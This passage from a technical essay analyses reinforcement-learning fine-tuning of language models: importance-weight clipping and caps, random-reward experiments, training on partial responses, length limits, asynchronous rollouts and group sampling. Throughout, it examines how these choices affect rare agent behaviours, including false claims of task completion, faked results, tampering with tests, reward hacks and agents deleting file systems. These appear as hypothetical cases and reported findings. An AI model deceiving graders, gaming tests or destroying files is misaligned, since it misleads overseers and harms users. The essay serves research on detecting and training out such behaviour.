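and the optimiser treats ŵ as a constant. MiniMax set ε_low so large that the lower limit had no effect. The gradient is then min(w, 1 + ε_high) A ∇log p, which is a plain cap on the single-token weight. A token above the limit keeps the fraction (1 + ε_high)/w of its gradient. According to Xu (2025), the later MiniMax-M2 and Meta's ScaleRL recipe also use CISPO. Su and colleagues propose a compromise, GPPO, in which a token that PPO would have clipped keeps a weight equal to the limit it crossed.

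The table gives the weight that multiplies A ∇log p under each rule, with ε at 0.2 for PPO and GPPO.

| | Rewarded token, w = 10 | Penalised token, w = 10 | Penalised token, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Plain cap or CISPO, limit 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| PPO clip | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPPO | 1.2 | 10 | 0.8 |

The middle column matters for unwanted behaviour. If an exploit's opening token has become ten times as likely since the old model wrote the rollouts, PPO penalises it with the full weight of 10, while a cap of 2 reduces the penalty to a fifth. But the full weight also keeps all of the variance. In the last column, PPO stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen by a fifth, while GPPO keeps penalising it with more than the correct weight.

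### A cap can change which policy gets evaluated

IMPALA, a DeepMind system from 2018, trained game-playing agents on many machines at once. The machines that generated the play ran slightly older policies than the one being trained. Its correction method, *V-trace*, capped the importance weights when estimating how much reward a policy would earn. Espeholt and colleagues, who built the system, worked out what the capped estimate converges to. It is the exact value of a different policy, which takes each action a with a probability proportional to

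min(C μ(a), p(a)).

Suppose the target policy takes the first of two actions 10% of the time and the behaviour policy takes it 1% of the time. With a cap of 1, the first action gets min(0.01, 0.10) = 0.01 and the other gets min(0.99, 0.90) = 0.90. These values are then rescaled to add up to one, so V-trace evaluates the target policy as if it took the first action 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%, of the time.

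If the action scores −100 and the other scores 0, the policy's true value is −10, but V-trace converges to about −1.1. The estimate looks reliable because it is stable, but it understates the harm by a factor of nine. The error disappears only when the behaviour policy starts taking the action more often.

### Which tokens reach the limit

MiniMax developed CISPO after GRPO failed to produce long reasoning in its new model. In controlled comparisons, *MiniMax-M1* identified the PPO clip as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Wait", "Recheck" and "Aha" often mark points where a model reconsiders. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios tended to be high once training began to change those probabilities. After the first update on a batch, the clip removed their gradients. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, so such a word could receive no direct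 signal in 15 of them.

That account is qualitative. In the accompanying experiment, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was trained and then tested on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. CISPO matched the score of DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper limit, in half as many steps. This result supports the method but does not isolate the effect of the reflective words.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28, and measured the probabilities of the clipped tokens. Most had a probability below 0.15 when the model generated them. When the researchers stopped clipping tokens with a probability below 0.1, and changed nothing else, the training reward rose substantially faster, so the clipping had been removing useful signal.

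They then lifted the two limits separately for these rare tokens. Lifting only the upper limit kept the model's output varied but barely sped up learning. Lifting only the lower limit, which lets penalties continue, made early learning much faster, but the output's variety later collapsed and the reward fell. Lifting both worked best. In this experiment, losing penalties on rare tokens slowed learning more than losing rewards did, although accounts of clipping usually stress the lost rewards.

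Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and the clip removes its gradient, although the probability has changed by only about one percentage point. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the change is about 19 times as large, but its ratio is 0.81, just inside the limits. A limit on the ratio is therefore strictest where a change has the least effect on the model's overall output. This is a good argument about stability, but for a behaviour that is rare but very harmful, a hundredfold rise can matter more than a change of 19 percentage points in a harmless token.

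Plain caps did badly in the same study. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Performance eventually collapsed with uncapped single-token weights, but it collapsed sooner and was substantially worse when the weights were capped. Adding a cap to a variant of PPO had the same effect. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the cap systematically weakened the signal from rare tokens.

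They treat their capped method as equivalent to CISPO, so their result conflicts with MiniMax's. The two companies' models, data and numbers of updates per batch all differed, and a recipe that learns quickly for a while can still collapse later. In a larger test by Qi and colleagues, on a 30-billion-parameter model, CISPO was among the methods that became unstable. But MiniMax completed a three-week training run with CISPO, so capped weights do not always cause a collapse.

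### A cap that depends on the token's probability

A fixed cap treats a weight of 3 the same way for every token. In September 2026, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposed *calibrated importance sampling*, in which the cap varies with the token's probability. The cap applies to the ratio between the training engine's probability p and the inference engine's probability q for the same token, when both engines use the same parameters.

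The method starts from an identity. Let d be the difference between the two engines' log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)). Then

p/q = p + (1 − p) eᵈ.

The paper measured d on a large model and found that its typical spread changed by less than a factor of two across all values of p. The same numerical disagreement therefore produces a large ratio for an unlikely token and a ratio close to 1 for a likely one. A fixed cap on the ratio mostly affects unlikely tokens, even if the engines disagree about them no more than about other tokens.

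Calibrated importance sampling limits eᵈ to 1 + λ instead, which is the same as using the weight

min(p/q, 1 + λ(1 − p)).

With the paper's λ of 2.3, the cap is about 3.3 for a very unlikely token, 2 for a token with probability 0.565, and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. The token in the earlier example, whose correct weight is 10, would keep a third of that weight instead of a fifth.

The accompanying theorem bounds the mean squared error of an estimate made from n tokens. If no token's gradient is larger than b, and the tokens' contributions are independent, the error is at most

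b² × (average weight cut off)² + (b²/n) × (average squared weight after the cap).

The first term, the bias, does not depend on n. The second shrinks as n grows and, with λ at 2.3, is at most 10.9 b²/n. The theorem bounds the error relative to a gradient with exact single-token weights, and that gradient already omits most of the correction for a whole response. As the paper notes, any finite cap has a bound of this kind, so the theorem does not show that the calibrated version is better.

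The bound is also a poor measure of the effect on a single rare behaviour, because it averages the weight removed by the cap across all tokens. In the example with a fixed cap of 2, the rare token's weight is cut by 8, from 10, so it loses 80% of its gradient. But the token turns up only once in 10,000 choices, so this cut adds just 0.0008 to the average, and the bound can still be very small.

The experiments trained three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, on grade-school mathematics problems. Each figure below is the accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

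| | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| Exact single-token weights | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

The calibrated cap had the highest average on all three models, even against methods not shown here, but some of the gaps are small. On Qwen1.5, for example, a method that drops tokens with extreme ratios scored 34.2 ± 0.6. The fixed cap beat exact weights on two of the three models, so it was not generally harmful here, unlike in the tests by Qi and colleagues.

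In the paper's measurements, the calibrated cap had less than half the bias of the fixed cap for tokens with a probability below 0.3. Its total bias was also somewhat lower (0.0064 against 0.0078), and it added less variance than exact weights did (0.0081 against 0.0132).

Another test on Qwen1.5 tightened the fixed cap to 1.13, so that it affected 4.3% of tokens, close to the calibrated cap's 3.8%. Average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's. The paper concludes that the same amount of truncation is harmful when it falls on unlikely tokens. However, the two caps affected similar numbers of tokens but did not remove similar amounts of weight. The calibrated cap mostly trims small amounts from likely tokens. The experiment shows that a tight fixed cap can ruin training, but not how much of the damage comes from where the bias falls and how much from its size.

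### Random rewards that change a model

If rewards are assigned at random, training should not favour any behaviour on average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the expected advantage is zero. Without clipping, the expected gradient is also zero. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding each answer with probability one half, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

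Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. With random rewards, the share rose to as much as 95.6%. Answers with code were correct much more often, so using code more often could explain much of the gain. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a similarly useful habit, gained little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the PPO clip. Suppose advantages are +1 or −1 at random, and earlier updates on the batch have brought a token's ratio to 1.3. If the token is in a rewarded answer, the clip removes its gradient. If it is in a penalised answer, the gradient survives with a weight of 1.3. The average is a downward push of 0.65, although it should be zero. At a ratio of 0.7 the reverse happens, and the average is an upward push of 0.35. The clip therefore pulls the token's probability back towards its value under the old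 model, even though the advantages are random.

The clip's downward push depends on a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it passes 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible. Shao and colleagues infer that the clip holds back rare choices and lets common ones become more likely. In their experiment, the average probability of the model's chosen tokens rose with the clip and stayed roughly constant without it.

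They also removed the effect of the clip in three ways, either by deleting it from the code or by changing one of two batch sizes so that the model made only one update per set of rollouts and the ratios stayed at 1. None of these changes gave a reliable improvement. The runs with changed batch sizes stayed fairly steady, but they made only an eighth as many updates. With the clip deleted, the expected gradient was zero, yet individual models changed a great deal. Results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy.

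Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same main settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) and disputed the explanation. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs often improved without it and sometimes got worse with it. They concluded that the clip's bias neither provides a useful learning signal nor causes the gains. But *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over different outputs, consistently fell with the clip and rose without it.

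As part of their case, they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction. But this compares only average sizes, not directions. The unclipped part is noise that points in no particular direction, so over n updates it accumulates roughly in proportion to √n, while a bias that always points the same way accumulates in proportion to n. If the noise were 17 times as large as the bias in each update, their accumulated totals would be equal after 17², or 289, updates. The calculation therefore does not rule out the clip as a cause. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence against the clip being the cause.

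Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how often a model is already right. If a group of G answers contains k correct ones, random rewards shift the total advantage of the correct answers up or down with a variance of k(G − k)/(4G). In a group of 16, the variance is 1 when half the answers are correct and 0.44 when 14 are. Stronger models should therefore train more smoothly, and a strong version of Llama did improve with random rewards. However, the same formulas imply that this total advantage averages zero at every value of k, so they explain why strong models fluctuate less but not why they improve on average.

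*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that falling entropy consistently drives the changes under random rewards, across many model families. Chen and colleagues agree that the clip lowers entropy but found that lower entropy does not always improve accuracy. On harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, adds a third possibility, that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review calls the question unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clip settings and models.

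The disagreement is mainly about why accuracy rose. Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026. Both they and Chen and colleagues found that, under random rewards, the clip made the model more concentrated on outputs it already favoured. For a rare behaviour, this finding matters more than the benchmark score, because a clip can make the behaviour rarer even when the rewards contain no information about it.

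### The case for a limit

Training can collapse when the weights are not capped. Chen and colleagues trained a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters on random rewards without clipping. Over the first 100 steps, its MATH-500 accuracy climbed 11 points to 76.6%. At about step 150, however, its gradients blew up and much of its performance was lost. Qi and colleagues saw their uncapped runs collapse even at a very low learning rate. An unbiased gradient is of little use if it regularly makes training collapse, because the model learns nothing about rare behaviours from a collapsed run.

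In a small batch, a cap can make the estimate more accurate even for the rare behaviour itself. If the earlier token, whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, has 10,000 chances to appear in a batch, it appears once on average. The uncapped estimate of the token's total is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 100% of the true value. With a cap of 2, the estimate averages 20% of the true value, with a standard deviation of 20%. Its typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is therefore 82%, compared with 100% for the uncapped estimate.

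The cap's advantage disappears once a batch contains more than about 1.5 examples on average. It also disappears over many batches if the two probabilities stay the same. After 1,000 batches, the error of the uncapped average is about 3%, while the capped average is still 80% too low. In practice, fresh rollouts come from a newer model that uses the token more often, so the token's correct weight moves back towards 1 and the cap stops affecting it. The cap then delays the learning of a rare behaviour instead of preventing it, as long as the behaviour keeps appearing in the rollouts.

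Stability may not require a limit on rare tokens. Qi and colleagues looked for the smallest restriction that would stop their uncapped run from collapsing, and found it was enough to block penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since generation. These tokens made up no more than 0.5% of updates. A looser threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. A token that started below 0.5 cannot fall by 0.5, so the restriction never applies to rare tokens. The test covered one small model. The weights remained uncapped, so rare tokens kept both their full gradient and their full variance.

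## Training on only part of each response

A weight cap keeps the weights small but introduces some bias. NAT, a method from Sang and colleagues, instead trains on a random part of each response and uses weights, sometimes very large ones, to keep the average right. The grader still scores the whole response, so NAT saves computation only in the learning step. In the version that saves the most, the weights are largest at the end of a response, where a model gives its answer or reports that it has finished a task.

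### Inverse-probability weighting

NAT keeps token t with probability pₜ. If it keeps the token, it multiplies the token's gradient gₜ by 1/pₜ. Averaged over the random choice, the token contributes

pₜ · (1/pₜ) · gₜ + (1 − pₜ) · 0 = gₜ.

Adding up the tokens' average contributions gives the full gradient, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This proof requires only that every token has a known, positive chance of being kept, and it holds even if keeping one token makes keeping another more likely.

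The second moment squares the weight:

pₜ · (1/pₜ)² · gₜ² = gₜ²/pₜ.

Halving the chance of keeping a token therefore doubles its second moment.

Sang and colleagues test two ways of choosing tokens. With *random tokens*, NAT keeps each token independently with probability 0.5 and gives it a weight of 2. With *random prefixes*, NAT picks a cutoff L between 1 and the response length T, with every value equally likely, and trains on the first L tokens. Token t survives if L is at least t, which is true for T − t + 1 of the T possible cutoffs. Hence

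pₜ = (T − t + 1)/T, and the weight is T/(T − t + 1).

The first token has a weight of 1, a token in the middle about 2, and the last token T. The experiments always kept at least 100 tokens, but this lowers the last token's weight only to T − 99.

For a response of 10,000 tokens with equally large gradients, training on random prefixes multiplies the sum of the tokens' second moments by 9.8. The last 100 tokens account for 53% of the new sum.

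Random tokens have much smaller weights but save little memory or time. To compute the probability of one token, a language model has to process all the tokens before it, so leaving out scattered tokens does not shorten the text it must process. On Qwen3-8B, random prefixes reduced peak memory by 18% and the time per update by 29%, while random tokens reduced neither.

### A false claim in the last 100 tokens

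Suppose an agent writes responses of 10,000 tokens, and in one rollout in 1,000 the last 100 tokens are a false claim that it completed the task. A run of 10,000 rollouts contains about ten such claims. With random prefixes, each claim has a 1% chance of being at least partly included, so about 90% of runs never train on any part of a false claim. In the other 10%, the included tokens from these claims have weights between 100 and 10,000.

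When the cut reaches a false claim, the claim counts on average 100 times as much as it should, which is ten times as much as all ten cases together should count. The table compares this with other ways of using about half the tokens. It assumes that the 100 tokens have identical gradients.

| | Runs that never train on a false claim | Largest weight | Standard deviation of the claims' total, relative to its correct value |
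|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.005% | 1 | 32% |
| Random tokens | 0.005% | 2 | 32% |
| Random prefixes | 90% | 10,000 | 440% |
| Whole response or first 100 tokens, by coin toss | 0.7% | 2 | 45% |
| Always the first half | 100% | 1 | 0% (the total is always zero) |

The same proof shows that all the methods except the fixed cut are unbiased. Training on random tokens does almost as well as full training because it keeps about 50 of the 100 tokens in every case. It would do worse if the claim depended on a single token, because it would drop that token half the time.

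The coin toss is not one of NAT's schemes. Sang and colleagues describe the uniform cutoff as a robust default that minimises the worst-case variance, but the coin toss gives a far lower variance for the last token of a response at about the same average length. It would save less memory and computation, since half the responses would stay at full length. Sang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that late tokens cause much of the variance, and they recommend not letting the chance of keeping those tokens fall too sharply. Very large weights can also trigger gradient clipping.

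Even when training skips the tokens that make a false claim, it still updates on the rest of the rollout. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if the grader accepts the false claim, training reinforces the work that led up to it. But an honest rollout might contain the same work and end by admitting that the task is unfinished. The two rollouts differ only in their last 100 tokens, so training that skips those tokens provides no direct signal about which ending earned the reward.

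### How well NAT's results support parity

Sang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, with five runs per method. The table shows part of their results, with 95% confidence intervals. Accuracy is the average over 16 attempts at each problem, and pass@16 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| | MATH accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 pass@16 |
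|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| Full training | 0.610 ± 0.031 | 0.259 ± 0.027 | 0.469 ± 0.037 |
| Random tokens | 0.610 ± 0.050 | 0.190 ± 0.066 | 0.360 ± 0.105 |
| Random prefixes | 0.670 ± 0.093 | 0.170 ± 0.079 | 0.405 ± 0.081 |
| Always the first half | 0.361 ± 0.265 | 0.037 ± 0.076 | 0.072 ± 0.159 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Full training | 0.768 ± 0.003 | 0.257 ± 0.017 | 0.475 ± 0.024 |
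| Random tokens | 0.768 ± 0.006 | 0.245 ± 0.009 | 0.474 ± 0.056 |
| Random prefixes | 0.764 ± 0.010 | 0.236 ± 0.014 | 0.442 ± 0.040 |
| Always the first half | 0.633 ± 0.004 | 0.190 ± 0.013 | 0.488 ± 0.033 |

The paper concludes that both random methods match full training, because their confidence intervals overlap with full training's on every benchmark, but overlapping intervals do not show that the methods perform equally well. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on random tokens gave a score 23% lower than full training on AIME 2024 pass@16. If these are standard t-intervals, a direct test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is weak evidence, since a dozen such comparisons are possible for this model, and random prefixes did better than full training on MATH. The results for this model are consistent with equal performance and also with a substantial loss.

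On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the intervals for training on part of each response were wider than those for full training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, sometimes by a factor of three or more. An unbiased method with higher variance would produce this pattern, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The evidence for parity is much stronger on Qwen3-8B, where the differences were small. That model trained for two passes over the data instead of ten, at a twentieth of the learning rate, so the runs had less opportunity to diverge. Training was still long enough that always cutting responses at the halfway point lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks.

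The fixed cut gives the best evidence that the correction is worth having. It did worse than full training on all six measures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on most of them for Qwen3-8B. Its results also complicate the paper's argument that optimisers tolerate noise but not persistent bias, because they show that low variance in a single update does not guarantee consistent results after a full run. A fixed cut adds no random noise to an update, yet its results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied more between runs than those of any other method.

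None of these measurements covers rare behaviours. Besides accuracy, time and memory, the paper tracked entropy, which ended at the same level with both random methods as with full training. Accuracy depends on final answers, which come late but appear in nearly every response. Random prefixes kept 54–56% of the tokens, which implies an average response length of roughly 1,000 tokens. At that length, about 110 of every 1,000 cuts reach the last 100 tokens, so training still includes many final answers. It would include very few examples of a behaviour that occurs in those last 100 tokens once in 1,000 rollouts.

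Generation times suggest that training may have changed the model's behaviour in a way that accuracy scores didn't show. NAT does not alter how the model generates text, but on Qwen3-8B, generation time per step fell from about 317 seconds to 180 with random prefixes and 181 with the fixed cut. With random tokens, it was 319. Shorter responses would explain the drop, but so would some difference in how the machines ran.

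### Training on a random fifth of the tokens

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a random 20% of tokens. Average accuracy on held-out mathematics problems was 42.60%, compared with 43.55% for training on all tokens. The paper divided the sum of the kept tokens' gradients by the number of kept tokens, without 1/p weights. In a long response, this is nearly the same as keeping the original denominator and giving each kept token a weight of 5.

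In a separate experiment with more data, the averages were 33.70 ± 0.71 and 34.39 ± 0.47. The reward during training lagged further behind, which Li and colleagues attribute to the extra noise. These results are further evidence that training on scattered random tokens preserves average performance. For the false claim, this scheme would keep about 20 of the 100 tokens in every case. If the claim depended on a single token, about 14% of runs would never train on that token.

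Other ways of choosing the same share of tokens did much worse. Training on only the first 20% of each response left accuracy close to zero. Training on only the last 20% did better, but still much worse than full training. Li and colleagues suggest that tokens near the answer carry a more direct signal about the outcome, while Sang and colleagues speculate that late tokens may be noisier and less valuable for learning. If Li and colleagues are right, random prefixes least often include the part of the response that matters most.

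### Length limits and early stopping

Some methods for making training more efficient drop parts of responses without reweighting the rest to compensate. Often no weight could compensate, because inverse-probability weighting requires every part to have a known, nonzero chance of being included. A length limit, for example, gives everything beyond it zero chance of being included.

Token limits can affect many responses. When *TAILROLL* gave a 14-billion-parameter model a limit of about 16,000 tokens on competition problems, a tenth of its responses were longer than 15,840 tokens. An 8,000-token limit would have removed roughly the second half of each of these responses, which could include a late correction or an admission that the model is stuck.

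A length limit can also change which behaviour the reward encourages. Li and colleagues gave a score of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a response with no marked final answer. A response that hit their limit of 8,192 tokens before answering therefore scored worse than a wrong answer, even if it was about to reach the correct one. They also applied an additional penalty to overlong responses. Under such rules, training favours a quick guess over careful work that exceeds the limit.

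*TAILROLL* also tests stopping slow rollouts early. Once at least three rollouts in a group are complete, the system may stop a slow one and exclude its partial text from the update. The average reward was 0.779 without stopping, 0.830 when at most 2% of rollouts could be stopped per step, 0.823 with a 5% limit, and 0.758 with a 10% limit. The paper suggests that the 10% limit may have removed useful long rollouts, but it did not isolate the cause. It also cautions that the results do not show that stopping leaves learning unaffected in general. Each setting had only one run of 40 steps, and an average reward can rise simply because it leaves out the slow, difficult attempts.

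*T1* (2026), which trained an agent to do tasks in a command-line terminal, shows more clearly what gets lost. The system starts 560 attempts, uses the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561. The cancelled attempts were concentrated in the hardest kinds of task, which the paper calls a selection bias. Shuffling the tasks does not help, because the selection happens after the attempts start.

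Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about 20 percentage points on medium tasks, but by only about 3 on hard ones. The cancellations may have contributed to this, but hard tasks are also harder to learn. Behaviours that appear after a long struggle are most at risk, such as tampering with a test once honest attempts have failed, or persisting until a solution works.

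*RollPacker* (2025) tries to avoid the distortion by queueing the prompts of aborted rollouts and processing them later in separate long rounds. The paper argues that this changes only the order of the data. That may be true for prompts that always need long responses, but not for a rare behaviour that makes an otherwise short response long. Suppose the system defers 1% of single-response prompts, and a behaviour appears once in 1,000 responses and always causes a deferral. If the system discards the aborted response and generates a new one, the new one has only a one in 1,000 chance of showing the behaviour. The behaviour's rate in the training data is then 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. Resuming the aborted response instead would avoid this loss.

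### Asynchronous training favours whatever finishes first

*APRIL* (2025) describes fully asynchronous systems, in which workers continuously add rollouts to a shared buffer while the training engine removes them. If the engine takes whatever is ready, it gets the quick responses first. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short responses dominate the first batches. MiniMax's *Forge* also describes short, easy tasks filling the early data and hard ones clustering later, which destabilises training.

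If the system drops nothing, the mix of short and long responses eventually recovers, because long responses then finish as often as the system starts them. But by then the model has already learned from mostly short responses. If a rare exploit is quick and the honest solution is slow, training may reinforce the exploit before the model has trained on many honest successes.

DeepSeek discards some of the early short responses and limits how many rollouts from each dataset can run at once. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, sorting the finished rollouts into groups by length, and taking one from each group for every batch. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a buffer that lets the system work on later batches while long rollouts finish. Baidu calls the resulting data distribution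 unbiased, but this claim is about the mix of rollouts, not the gradient.

Weighting can correct a bias that comes only from speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), whose agents run programs that take very different amounts of time, found that ordinary distributed training quickly settled on faster but worse actions. It corrected for this by weighting each update by the action's duration. In one hour, a worker can try a one-minute action 60 times or a ten-minute action six times, and weighting by minutes gives both a total weight of 60. This is inverse-probability weighting again, since the sampling rate is proportional to one divided by the duration. It has the same weakness, because the slow action's total depends on only six samples, and an action that always times out gets no weight.

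### Resuming a response with a newer model

Many systems pause a slow rollout while the model updates, then let the new version continue the text, instead of stopping the rollout for good. A single response may then come from several versions. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories*, show that importance weighting can still be unbiased, provided each token's ratio uses the version that wrote that token. A response never returns to an earlier position, so these versions together define one behaviour policy for the whole response. The average over many responses is unbiased even if each has a different behaviour policy.

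Tong and colleagues also argue that this probably gives a lower variance than finishing the response with the old version, because newer versions are usually closer to the current model. That would help with late behaviours, since the newest version writes the end of the response. But the proof covers only the weights, not the effect of selecting responses by when they finish.

The ratios must also use the probabilities the system actually used during generation. DeepSeek saves the old version's intermediate results and reuses them after an update, so the new version continues from results it would not have produced itself. Upstage recalculates those results instead. With DeepSeek's approach, the probabilities recorded during generation would give the correct ratio, but probabilities recalculated from the new version alone might not.

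Both companies also exclude tokens generated too many updates ago, which removes the beginning of long responses instead of the end. Suppose ten successive versions of the model each write a tenth of a response, and only tokens from the last four count as fresh. Training then covers only the final 40%. Upstage drops a response if its share of fresh tokens is below a threshold, so with a threshold of one half, this response would have no effect on training. If an agent decides early to fake its results and then works for a long time, training may penalise the fake report but give no direct signal about the decision. A random prefix usually includes the decision but misses the report.

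Upstage excludes rollouts that fail because of file-system errors or container crashes, so that the model is not penalised for faulty infrastructure. DeepSeek found that its agents sometimes caused such failures themselves by deleting critical programs or the whole file system, and it counts a crash that an agent causes as a failed attempt. If a filter misclassified such a crash as an infrastructure fault, the model would not be penalised for highly destructive behaviour.

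## Sampling fewer rollouts, and checking fewer of them

Training on part of each response still requires the model to write every response in full. Developers can save more by generating fewer rollouts per prompt, dropping some before the update, or sending only some to an expensive grader. A smaller sample is more likely to miss a rare behaviour. An update that makes common answers more likely can make an unsampled answer less likely, even if it is correct, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

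### How a missing answer loses probability

We can treat one prompt as a choice from a fixed list of answers. The model gives each answer a score, called a logit, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a common correct answer has a probability of 49%, a rare correct answer has 1%, and fifty wrong answers have 1% each. A group of eight rollouts happens to contain the common correct answer four times and four different wrong answers once each. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, then without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one has −0.5.

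The update then works in three steps:

1. It raises the common answer's logit by 4 × 0.5/8 = 0.25, times the step size, and lowers the logit of each sampled wrong answer by 0.0625. The rare answer's logit stays where it was.
2. Softmax divides by the new total. An answer becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability. Here the average is 0.49 × 0.25 − 0.04 × 0.0625 = 0.12.
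3. The rare answer's logit rose by 0.12 less than the average, so its probability falls by 12% times the step size.

With a step size of 0.1, the total probability of correct answers rises from 50% to about 50.6%, while the rare correct answer drops from 1% to 0.988%. The rare answer loses the same share of its probability as the 46 wrong answers that were also missing from the group.

The rare answer's probability falls only partly because the sample missed it. If one of the four correct rollouts had been the rare answer, its probability would still have fallen by 0.3%. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, it falls by 1.0%. Even the exact gradient lowers it here, because plain gradient ascent pushes hardest on correct answers that are already common. The group size N scales this average only by (N − 1)/N. It has more effect on how widely single updates vary around the average, and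 on what the optimiser does with them.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of the update, that when the sampled answers are mostly correct, a correct answer missing from the sample can lose probability even as the total probability of correct answers rises. The update can lower the missing answer's logit slightly, and normalisation can reduce its probability further.

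They build on a formula for that total from *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The sampled answers never lower the total, but the unsampled ones can. An unsampled answer with probability p has an expected contribution proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, which shrinks as the group size N grows, so a large enough group makes the total rise. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, going from 16 rollouts to 512 shrinks this contribution by only 0.5%. The contribution hardly affects the total because p² is one in ten billion. We can therefore infer little about a rare answer from a guarantee about the total.

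### The chance of updating without a rare behaviour

Plyusov and colleagues also work out how often a group produces an update but misses a given set of correct answers. Write μ for the model's success rate on the prompt (no longer for the behaviour policy) and τ for the probability of the rare set. All N rollouts miss the set with probability (1 − τ)^N. This includes two cases in which the group produces no update, because every reward is the same. Either all the rollouts are correct but outside the set, with probability (μ − τ)^N, or all are wrong, with probability (1 − μ)^N. Subtracting both gives

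(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The table gives this probability for a prompt that the model solves half the time.

| How often the behaviour occurs | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 rollouts | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Groups of two often produce no update, so they rarely change the probability of an answer that wasn't sampled. Groups of eight nearly always produce an update but rarely contain the behaviour. Much larger groups usually include a behaviour that occurs once in 100 rollouts, but no practical group size would usually include one that occurs once in 100,000.

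The formula depends only on what the grader rewards, so it also applies to a reward hack that passes the grader, though in that case missing the behaviour is good luck. If the hack is the *only* way to pass, τ equals μ and the formula gives zero, so every update on that prompt includes the hack and reinforces it. This makes impossible or nearly impossible tasks especially risky.

The same argument works for a set of wrong answers that the grader penalises. If that set has probability φ, the chance of updating without it is

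(1 − φ)^N − μ^N − (1 − μ − φ)^N.

At μ = 0.5 this gives the same numbers as before, but an easy prompt gives different ones. With a success rate of 95%, a penalised behaviour in one of every 100 rollouts and groups of eight, 66% of groups produce no update, 26% produce an update without the behaviour and 8% produce one that includes it. Only groups with a failure produce an update, so nearly a quarter of the updates on this prompt include the behaviour.

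### Intermediate group sizes did worst

Plyusov and colleagues first tested the effect in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The correct actions together started with 63% of the probability, but nearly all of them had only about 0.006% each. The team ran 1,000 updates with group sizes from 2 to 131,072. They measured the total probability of correct actions and how much of their initial probability those actions had kept. The second measure counted only losses, so one action's gain could not hide another's loss.

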